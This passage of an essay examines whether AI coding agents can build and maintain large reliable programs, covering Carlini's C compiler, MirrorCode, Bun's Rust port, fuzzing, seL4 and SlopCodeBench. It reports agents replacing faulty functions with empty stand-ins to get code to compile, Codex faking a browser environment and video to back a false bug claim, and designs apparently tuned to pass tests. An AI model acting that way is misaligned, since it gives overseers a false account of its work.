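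The compiler also had serious faults. Near the end of the project, the agents often broke working features when they added new ones, so Carlini built stricter automatic checks. Carlini tried hard to get the remaining problems fixed but did not fully succeed, and fixes still frequently caused regressions. The compiler's output with all optimisations on was less efficient than GCC's with all of them off. Its Rust code was reasonable but nowhere near as good as an expert's.

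The claim about Linux needs qualifying, because Claude's compiler can't build the version for x86 processors, which most PCs use, without help from GCC. These processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that code instead. The assembler and linker written for Claude's compiler, which turn its output into a finished program, were also still unreliable, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.

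Carlini judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Naur would have expected such trouble once a program outgrew anyone's theory of it. But earlier models had reached their limits much sooner, on smaller parts of the same job, so the project gives no reason to think the limit will stay at 100,000 lines.

### An expert's view of the design

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the design in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that the first large set of changes laid out the whole architecture, which followed the classic structure of a compiler, and that the major parts had excellent design documents. He compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and considered it a milestone that a model had kept an architecture coherent across many interacting parts. This is evidence against Irwin's mid-2025 diagnosis, at least for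 a familiar kind of program.

To Lattner, several of the flawed design choices also seemed aimed at passing the tests, whereas a human engineer would have built something more general. Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite, and thought the project's list of reported bugs confirmed this. Reinforcement learning that rewards only passed tests would tend to encourage such designs, although a designer told to satisfy a test suite might produce them without that training.

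Lattner also explained why compilers suit a language model. Compilers have clear layers and consistent names, and the result either works or doesn't. Decades of textbooks and open code show how to build one. Lattner saw nothing new in Claude's compiler design. He argued that current systems do well where success is measurable, but that nobody can write a test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

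*The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, an essay by a developer at the database company RavenDB, is harsher. It argues that many of the compiler's faults are built into its architecture, so nobody can fix them one by one, and that building a production-quality compiler with AI would cost about as much as writing one directly. The essay gives no figures for the cost. Its assessment covers one model's output in early 2026, and cheaper, better models would change both the cost and the quality.

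### Programs rebuilt without their source

Newer models have attempted similar jobs under tighter controls. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, agents rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. An agent gets the documentation and some example tests. It can run the original program any number of times but can't see the source code or use the internet. Epoch AI points out that the agent therefore has to devise a structure for the whole program rather than translate the original piece by piece.

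A task counts as solved only if the agent's version produces exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so a program that only stored the expected answers would fail.

Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Under the benchmark's rule the task wasn't solved, though the failed test, on an obscure command for dates, hardly matters for most purposes.

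The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the solve rates at launch as 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The agents failed mostly on big, intricate programs. The benchmark's paper, as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 466*, reports at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% for four more. The agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

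The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that models successfully rebuilt some, including pkl, an Apple configuration language with about 61,000 lines of code. The paper may count near-perfect versions as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree. If Opus 4.7's version of pkl was even close to perfect, it is an impressive follow-up to Carlini's compiler, because pkl also has to process a programming language, and its parts depend closely on one another.

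Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard drops the small programs, has agents write each of the other 15 in two languages, and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Because these rules differ from those used in June, the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved.

Clark thinks the most important result is that agents can learn how an unfamiliar program works by experimenting with it. That would be a modest form of what Chollet calls intelligence, since the agent must learn during the task. Agents do seem to experiment in this way. On the original *ProgramBench*, a similar set of 200 tasks that Meta released in May 2026, four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to probe the program they had to copy, according to Vetto.

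*ChiProgramBench* (2026) extends the idea to electronic circuits. An agent sends signals to a circuit's pins, observes the response and designs a circuit meant to behave the same way. In results from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded fully in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20. With guidance on the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25. The successful copies were somewhat wasteful, as Claude's compiler had been. On average, GPT-6 Astra's took up 24% more area than the originals and used 51% more power, while Opus 5.5's took up 10% more area and used 14% more power.

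### Freelance work and human judges

Tests of this kind can't show whether models are improving at work that a computer can't score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the original brief and files. Three people compared each result with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good.

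In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially visual or interactive work.

By November 2026, success rates were much higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, its own predecessor. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work that people judge as a whole, is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only at tasks a computer can grade.

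This evidence is weaker when applied to system engineering. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out back-end development, the part of a service that users don't see, because the judges couldn't easily evaluate it on their web platform. In the 2025 study, judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, and nobody tested whether a new feature could be added six months later.

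### Familiar programs

MirrorCode's programs are open source, so their code has probably appeared in the models' training data. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some with them. It concluded that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them. Vetto adds that a model that has seen a program's code may still be unable to work back to it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other.

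The same doubt applies to the C compiler. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Lattner was sure their training data included the code of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. He thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. He didn't consider this a flaw, because he had learned from GCC himself when building Clang.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from companies, with jobs such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Because the code was private, no model can have memorised it. In September 2026 the best agent, Fable 5.1, completed 38.8%. So agents can do useful work on systems they have never seen, though they fail more often than they succeed. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and without equally hard tasks on public code there is no way to tell how much unfamiliarity lowered the score.

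A model can also benefit from familiarity with a kind of program without having memorised a particular one. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can build them one small piece at a time. This seems true of a toolkit with 40 separate commands, but much less true of a language like pkl. The argument also implies that agents should do best on well-known kinds of program, yet their worst result was on ruff, and programs that check and format code are very common. Size and intricacy probably explain that failure better than novelty does.

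### What a finished program leaves out

Rebuilding an existing program skips deciding what to build, which Brooks thought was the hardest part. In terms of the information argument, the original program supplies almost all the information that the request leaves out. An agent that doesn't know how gotree handles an empty file can run gotree on one and see. No client could answer so many questions so quickly and consistently, and many clients wouldn't know the answers.

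Models score lower on tests that come closer to design, but some of those scores are rising too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes to open-source projects against detailed criteria for correctness and design, following a method in which the projects' maintainers set out what they would accept. In October 2026 Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that in its experience models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. Yet in Anthropic's table, scores on the same benchmark rise from 32.4% for Fable 5.1 to 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

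Snorkel AI builds benchmarks for tasks that agents still fail, and its results are more mixed. One benchmark measures how well an agent designs a software library for other agents to use, and the best model, Opus 5.5, passes 48.9% of the time. Another tests for the correctness and taste of a senior engineer. Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, both scored 34.7% on it, so a newer version doesn't always have better judgment.

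The hardest objection to answer is that the agents in both projects had an oracle to check their work against. Carlini's agents could use GCC, and MirrorCode's could use the original program. Companies have such an oracle when they replace an old system or move it to another programming language, but not when they build something new or change what a system does. Even with GCC available, Carlini had to keep watching for the agents' mistakes and writing new tests to catch them, so some of the judgment behind the compiler was Carlini's. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified, because it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

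The shortfall will be temporary only if agents learn to write good tests from vague requests and to notice when those tests are wrong. Anthropic, which sells Fable 5.2, says its own testing shows that the model tests its work as it goes, questions conclusions it has inherited and can coordinate more than a thousand other agents for days. But METR found in November that none of the models' designs for new AI tests were useful. That is evidence against the shortfall being temporary, although designing a test for frontier models is harder than testing a payroll system.

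## The case that reliability comes from checking, whoever writes the code

A model that judges its own work badly can still produce reliable software if something else catches its mistakes. Engineers who trust checking say the author's general intelligence is not sufficient for reliability, since able people write faulty software all the time. They say it isn't necessary either, because a fault does no harm if a check finds it before release and somebody fixes it.

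A little arithmetic shows the appeal. Suppose an author introduces F faults, and each of k independent checks catches a share c of the faults that reach it. The expected number that survive is

F(1 − c)^k.

If a careless author makes 100 mistakes and three successive checks each catch 80% of those that remain, 0.8 mistakes are left on average. If a careful author makes ten mistakes and the code gets only one such check, two are left. Extra checks can therefore make up for a much worse author, but only if the checks are independent and each has some chance of catching every kind of mistake. The first condition fails when a reviewer has the same blind spot as the author, and the second fails when a requirement is missing, because no check looks for it.

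### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a popular program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Some of Bun's crashes came from using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. Bun's team already ran a memory-error detector on every change and random tests around the clock, but these bugs still reached users. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most of them before the program can run, so moving to Rust would add a check that no programmer could forget.

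*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours discussing how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Rust's compiler also requires information about how long each piece of data stays valid, which wasn't in the Zig code. Agents worked this out for every field of every data structure, and two reviewing agents checked each answer.

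Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the Zig original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. When Sumner extended this to all the files, the agents began disrupting each other's work within about two minutes, because they shared one copy of the project and some ran version-control commands that affected the others. Sumner banned those commands and split the job among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

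After agents had untangled the dependencies between Bun's parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner asked for code that compiled, and some agents got it to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Throughout the project, Sumner preferred to fix the process that produced the code rather than the code itself.

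The last check before merging was Bun's own test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they work regardless of the language Bun is written in. Willison (2026) considers this crucial because the old tests could be used to check whether the new program behaved like the old one. On Linux the suite makes 1,386,826 assertions, each checking that a result is as expected. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days into the project, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code. The model's work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

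### What the reviewers and tests caught, and what they missed

The reviewing agents saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one file, the new code passed a data channel to a library called libuv to close. Libuv doesn't close a channel immediately, and needs the channel's memory until it does. But Rust's automatic clean-up, which was the reason for the project, releases memory at the end of a block of code. Libuv would have kept using memory that Rust had already released, and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer spotted the fault and proposed the fix.

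Other faults got through, and by July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion always evaluates the expression it contains. The Rust version that the agents chose is left out of the build that users get, along with the expression inside it. One such assertion contained the instruction that added a file to a list, so the feature failed for users even though it worked for developers.

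Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, which was up to 2,048. As a result, the limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Neither the two reviewers nor more than a million assertions caught the error, presumably because no test used that many files.

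The Rust compiler's guarantees also have gaps. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler can't verify. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that dealt with C or C++ code. About a fifth of Bun was in C++, which Rust's compiler doesn't check at all. The rewrite therefore didn't make Bun memory-safe, but it did mark the risky places in the Rust code, which Zig had no way to do.

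The agents also had very little design work to do. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept Bun's architecture, so the team could maintain the result using what it already knew. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program while the agents changed the language. The port also kept any weaknesses in the design. Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, wrote in a critical essay, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, that code quality was Bun's main problem even before the port.

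Passing the tests did not make Bun ready for general release. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. But the stable release for everyone else did not come until August 20, 14 weeks after the merge.

Meanwhile, users grew impatient. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that open change requests from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days of July. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen listed several missed release dates and reported more than 5,000 open requests in total. Agents therefore seem to have been proposing changes faster than the project could accept them.

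At release, Bun (2026) reported more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 newly passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. In October, Sumner (2026) announced another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3*. The earlier release also contained many new features, so the port alone doesn't explain the 14 weeks. Even so, writing the code clearly took less time than the rest of the work.

### Using the old system as an oracle

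GitHub took a more gradual route when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. The models cost around $120,000, and the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

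GitHub's engineers replaced one component at a time in the version they were already shipping, and made 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate changes, which the team checked with automated tests and human review. If a release had a problem, the engineers could look first at the few components they had just replaced. Users ran the new code from early on, whereas most of Bun's users got the whole rewrite at once. Sumner had rejected gradual replacement for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

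In both projects, people reviewed part of the code and relied on tests for the rest. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines.

Both projects also had an older program to check against, as Carlini's agents had GCC. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss such a program's hidden behaviour. Users often depend on behaviour that a program's tests don't cover. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese programmer's record of upgrading to the new Bun, lists four things that broke, including a command that the new version no longer accepted and a loosely formatted configuration file that the old version had been able to read. The programmer blamed his own code for relying on the old behaviour, but it had worked until the upgrade.

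The same difficulty arose when Anthropic moved the service through which customers reach Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that checking the work on live systems like this one is harder than producing it, because users rely on quirks that the tests don't cover. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Comparison with a system in use can uncover requirements that nobody wrote down, but it can't show whether users still want them.

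### Random tests

A handwritten test suite contains only the cases someone thought of. In randomized testing, or fuzzing, one program keeps generating new inputs and another checks the results. To test the structural search tool from *SlopCodeBench*, an engineer could generate source files at random, insert a function call with varied arguments and line breaks into each, and check that the search finds it. Because the generator chooses where to put each call, no one has to work out the expected answers.

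*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes Centaur, a company that relied on this method almost entirely. Centaur designed processors that competed with Intel's. When Luu left in 2013, it had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 computers that ran tests day and night. About 80% of the computers generated and ran new tests. The rest reran old tests that had once found a fault, and one pass through them took three months. Designers ran a ten-minute selection of tests before submitting a change. Centaur had virtually no handwritten tests and didn't normally review code, yet by Luu's account it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

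Luu argues that running a thousand different tests is far more likely to find a fault than running the same test a thousand times. If a fraction p of random inputs trigger a fault, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If one input in a million triggers the fault, three million random tests reduce that chance to about 5%, while rerunning a fixed suite doesn't reduce it.

The value of p depends on how the engineer builds the generator. One of Bun's regressions was a crash on text that started with a certain two-byte mark followed by an odd number of bytes. Random data starts with that mark only once in 65,536 tries. An engineer who knows about such marks can make the generator add one every time, and then about half the tests will trigger the crash. If the generator produces only even lengths, no amount of computing will find the crash. After the port, Bun's team set up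 random tests of every parser, the parts that read structured text. The tests had run 100 billion times by July and led to around 15 proposed fixes.

In Luu's experience, a language model asked to write a random tester for an existing project usually finds real bugs within minutes, often serious ones. But as of June 2026, Luu found that these testers missed basic things a person would have covered even in a hurry. The models chose inputs poorly and didn't combine the conditions that trigger a bug well, even after Luu explained what to vary. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, describes models' ordinary tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu also found that most people who praised models' tests had done hardly any testing before.

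An agent's report that it has tested something is weaker evidence still. A check makes the ability of the code's author irrelevant only if the author can't tamper with the check. In 2025, Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, the claim didn't hold up. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug.

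Centaur's experience supports the view that good testing can replace code review, at least in a company that takes testing seriously. It doesn't show that reliability needs little human judgment. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort, and thinks that its career test engineers were probably the biggest difference between it and ordinary software firms. Centaur's processors were also compatible with Intel's, so its testers had an unusually detailed specification and existing chips to compare them with. Luu replies that the method has worked on every kind of software that sceptics have named as an exception. That is one engineer's experience, but others who tried the method on Luu's advice also found bugs immediately, including some in major web browsers.

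### Mathematical proof

Formal verification covers all of a program's behaviour, within stated assumptions, while random tests can only sample it. The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4* (2009).

They first wrote an abstract specification that says what each kernel operation does without saying how. They then proved that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification rules out. If B(C) is the set of all possible behaviours of the code and B(S) the set that the specification allows, the theorem is

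B(C) ⊆ B(S).

The proof goes through an intermediate, more detailed specification. At each level, Klein and colleagues showed that every step the lower version can take matches a permitted step of the version above it. A program called a proof assistant checked the whole argument. The C code therefore cannot crash, read memory through an invalid pointer or write past the end of a buffer, whatever calls a program running on the kernel makes to it.

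The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. The developers were skilled kernel programmers, so this is good evidence that code needs checking even when able people write it.

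Changes also took a lot of work. One late addition affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year. A proof can guarantee that a change is safe, but the work of redoing it may discourage people from making the change.

The theorem also depended on Klein and colleagues' unproved assumption that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof still does not rule out a faulty chip, or a specification that permits something its users would not have wanted.

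AI has begun to remove the heavy labour that such proofs required. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but turning it into steps that a computer could check was an enormous job.

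This is the strongest support for the view that the author doesn't matter. The checking program accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so it makes no difference whether the agents understood number theory or found the steps by trial and error. Proofs about software use the same kind of checker. An agent can propose a property that stays true as the program runs, see whether the proof goes through, and try another if it doesn't. The work behind seL4 took 20 person-years and would probably take far less now.

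But Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and anyone who knows school algebra can understand it. The abstract specification of seL4 takes about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. If agents had written both the specification and the proof, someone would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right kernel.

### Choosing what to check

The main objection to relying on checks is that somebody has to decide what to check for. No check on the search tool's first version would have predicted its later redesign. Tests can detect some signs of poor architecture, such as duplicate code or circular dependencies. But to test whether a design can accommodate change, an engineer has to guess what changes are coming.

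Security is a different problem, because attackers look for behaviour that nobody considered when writing the specification. Engineers can check for known kinds of weakness, and a proof can rule some of them out. Researchers later proved that seL4, correctly configured, prevents one program from reading another's data through the kernel. Their proof used a model of the computer that left out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long operations take.

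Fitness for purpose is hardest to test because it depends on the world outside the program. Before the Lufthansa accident, more checks against the mistaken specification would only have made people more confident in it.

So checking moves much of the need for good judgment from writing code to specifying what it should do. How much work this saves depends on the program. For sorting a list, the specification is that the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. This specification is shorter than any fast sorting method and much easier to get right. Other requirements apply to almost every program, so engineers can state them once and reuse them. For example, no program should write past the end of its memory, and few should crash on bad input. For a port, engineers can also require that the old and new versions agree. In all these cases, a very limited author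 with a good checker could produce reliable results.

Ready-made requirements help less with a new business system. To write tests for the earlier example of an incomplete request, someone still has to make the 20 open decisions. Engineer's Codex makes the same point about new products, whose builders have to settle how the system should work and whether some parts should exist at all, often by trial and error.

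Code that is quick to produce makes that trial and error easier. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a product built with no earlier human-written code to imitate. A team that began with three engineers directed Codex agents and merged roughly 1,500 changes in five months, ending up with about a million lines of code. That's an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day. At that rate, people can steer a project and try out the results, but they can't specify much of it in advance. The figures measure output and don't show how reliable the product was.

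### Whether AI can write the specification

If the judgment now lies in writing specifications and tests, the argument about general intelligence applies to whoever writes them. Agents already do some of this work. Claude drafted Bun's porting guide, and other agents documented how long the program's data had to stay valid. Later agents used both documents to determine what counted as correct. But the facts came from an existing program, and Sumner read the documents and chose the overall approach.

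Luu has tried to build a loop in which agents find and close the gaps in their own tests. As of mid-2026, the loop still needed outside information, either occasional advice from a person or evidence from the software in use. One of Luu's systems starts with a customer's complaint, proposes a fix, and then tries to improve the random tests so that they would have caught the fault. People review the fixes, and the system seems to work reasonably well. From the complaint, the agents learn something about users' needs that they could not have deduced from the code.

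Training might reduce models' weakness in writing tests. Luu was told that models are good at the things developers have built practice environments for, and wondered whether someone could build one for testing. Developers could plant known faults in working programs, then reward a model for every fault its tests catch and penalise it for tests that reject a correct program. This could teach a model to vary and combine inputs much as Centaur's engineers did. The model might not need general intelligence for this, because it would be learning a specialised skill with checkable answers.

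It is much harder to score decisions about what a payroll office needs, partly because two managers may want different things. An agent could interview the staff, build a version and watch where it causes trouble, as a human analyst would, but its tests would be limited by the questions it had thought to ask.

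## Experiments on whether AI-written code stays sound as it grows

Naur's account of programming predicts that a program will become harder to change if the people changing it don't understand its design. In 2026, several research groups tested whether this happens to code written by agents. Some let agents extend their own programs and measured the code at every stage. Others gave an agent the same task on human-written and agent-written code, or asked project maintainers whether they would accept an agent's changes.

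### Agents extending their own programs

Orlanski and colleagues wrote the 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* by hand and divided each into three to eight stages, for a total of 196. The programs include a backup scheduler, a password manager and a simulator for digital circuits. Each stage specifies only the program's external behaviour, and the agent decides how to organise the code. At the next stage, the agent gets new instructions and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests that determine its score. The agents in Carlini's compiler project had much more help, since most of the human effort there went into tests they could run.

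For the code-search tool described at the start, the first instructions define the command and the formats of the search rules and the output, which gives the exact position of every match. They don't cover other programming languages or structural search. By the third stage, rules can contain placeholders, so a pattern such as check($X, $X) has to match every call to "check" whose two arguments are the same text. The tool also has to report what the placeholder stood for and where each copy was. An agent can meet this requirement by designing a common interface for all kinds of search or by adding another branch to the existing search function. In one solution, that function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth stage and contained nearly all of the program's decision logic.

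A stage counts as strictly solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. A mistake about column numbers at the first stage can therefore keep every later stage from counting as strictly solved. Orlanski and colleagues also report an isolated score, which leaves out the tests from earlier stages, and a core score, which covers only behaviour that the instructions state or show. Of the 15 models they tested, GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, solving 29 of the 196 stages (14.8%). Its isolated score was 28.1%, and its core score was 66.8%, slightly below Opus 4.6's 67.3%. No model solved every stage of any problem.

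The best agents usually built the main features but missed less obvious cases. Results also got worse as the programs grew. Across the models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, and the pass rate on tests of error handling fell from 80.1% to 62.2%. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

These trends fit Naur's prediction, but they aren't strong evidence for it. Later stages may have harder requirements, and a long program takes more work to read even if it is well designed. The scores are also low partly because Orlanski and colleagues dropped any problem that leading agents could solve in a single attempt. They report no results for human programmers, so we can't tell how well a person would do working from the same prose with no tests to run.

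Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same problems, includes more recent models, though not yet Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, 16.3%, but solved only three more stages than GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 scored 13.3% and Opus 5.5 up to 14.3%, though Opus 5.5 has the best core score, 74.0%.

### Measuring decay

Test scores can't detect the kind of decay that Naur described, so Orlanski and colleagues measured the code as well. They had noticed that agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already complicated, and they designed a measure called structural erosion to capture this. It gives each function f a mass,

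mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where SLOC(f) is the function's length in lines and CC(f) is its cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of places where it branches. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

Erosion = (sum of mass(f) over functions with CC(f) > 10) / (sum of mass(f) over all functions).

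Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 30 × 10 = 300. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, which makes 200 for all ten. Erosion is 300/500 = 0.6. If an agent handles the next request inside the large function, and that function grows to a complexity of 40 and 144 lines, its mass rises to 480 and erosion to 480/680, or about 0.71. If the agent instead writes a separate function with a complexity of 10 and 49 lines, erosion falls to 300/570, or about 0.53.

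Because of the threshold, an agent could easily bring erosion down to zero by cutting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, even if the cuts made no sense. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a program for managing computing resources, Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function at the first stage, using Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. Opus had removed the standard tool and handled seven options by hand, repeating the same pair of branches for each instead of writing a shared function. Naur's group B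 made the same kind of mistake when it proposed patches that ignored what the compiler could already do.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at 13,667 points in their histories. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, against 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Average erosion differed little between hobby projects (0.33) and the most popular ones (0.37). Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects that had enough data, and it typically grew about a fifth as much per step as in the agents' programs.

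The comparison of growth rates is unreliable because the steps are so different. A stage in *SlopCodeBench* adds substantial features to a program that may be less than an hour old, while a step in a human project's history runs from one randomly chosen change to the next, and the project may have been stable for years. The agents were also told, unusually, that they only needed to write a program that fully met the specification, and a human programmer given the same instructions might write ugly code too.

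Better instructions helped when Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three GPT models. The first prompt listed habits to avoid, such as deep nesting, unnecessary checks and functions that do everything. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. The second asked for a plan before any code and cut erosion to 0.29. But the code still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per stage on average, and only GPT-5.4 with the first prompt ended with better code than it started with. The cleaner code also wasn't more correct, as GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the first prompt and to 8.2% with the second.

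The twofold gap in erosion between agents and people is therefore largely due to how the agents are prompted and run, but the gradual decay is harder to get rid of. Newer runs on the leaderboard support this. With a moderate reasoning budget, Opus 5.5's code had an erosion of 0.700. With a much larger budget, erosion fell to 0.495, but the cost per stage rose from $0.99 to $4.17 and the strict score fell slightly. GPT-6 Astra's best run has a verbosity of 0.158, lower than the human average. Snorkel AI doesn't list the prompt for each run, and some older runs used prompts that asked for clean code, so small differences between models mean little.

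It is also unclear how much the decay matters. If erosion made programs harder to extend, more eroded programs should fail more often at the next stage. But in an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.018 between erosion and the next stage's pass rate, which is practically zero. Erosion's correlation with the next stage's cost was 0.167. The program's line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

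The study is good evidence that agents pile logic into large functions, but weak evidence that this makes their programs fail within eight stages. A 240-line function is unpleasant for a person to work on, but it fits easily into a model's context. The harm might appear only after many more stages, or only when people have to read the code.

### The same task on human and agent code

A more direct test of whether agents' code is hard to build on is to have an agent build on it, and then have the same agent do the same job on human code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method they call CodeThread. They started from four collections of real issues in open-source projects. Each issue comes with the code from before the developers dealt with it and tests that check the solution.

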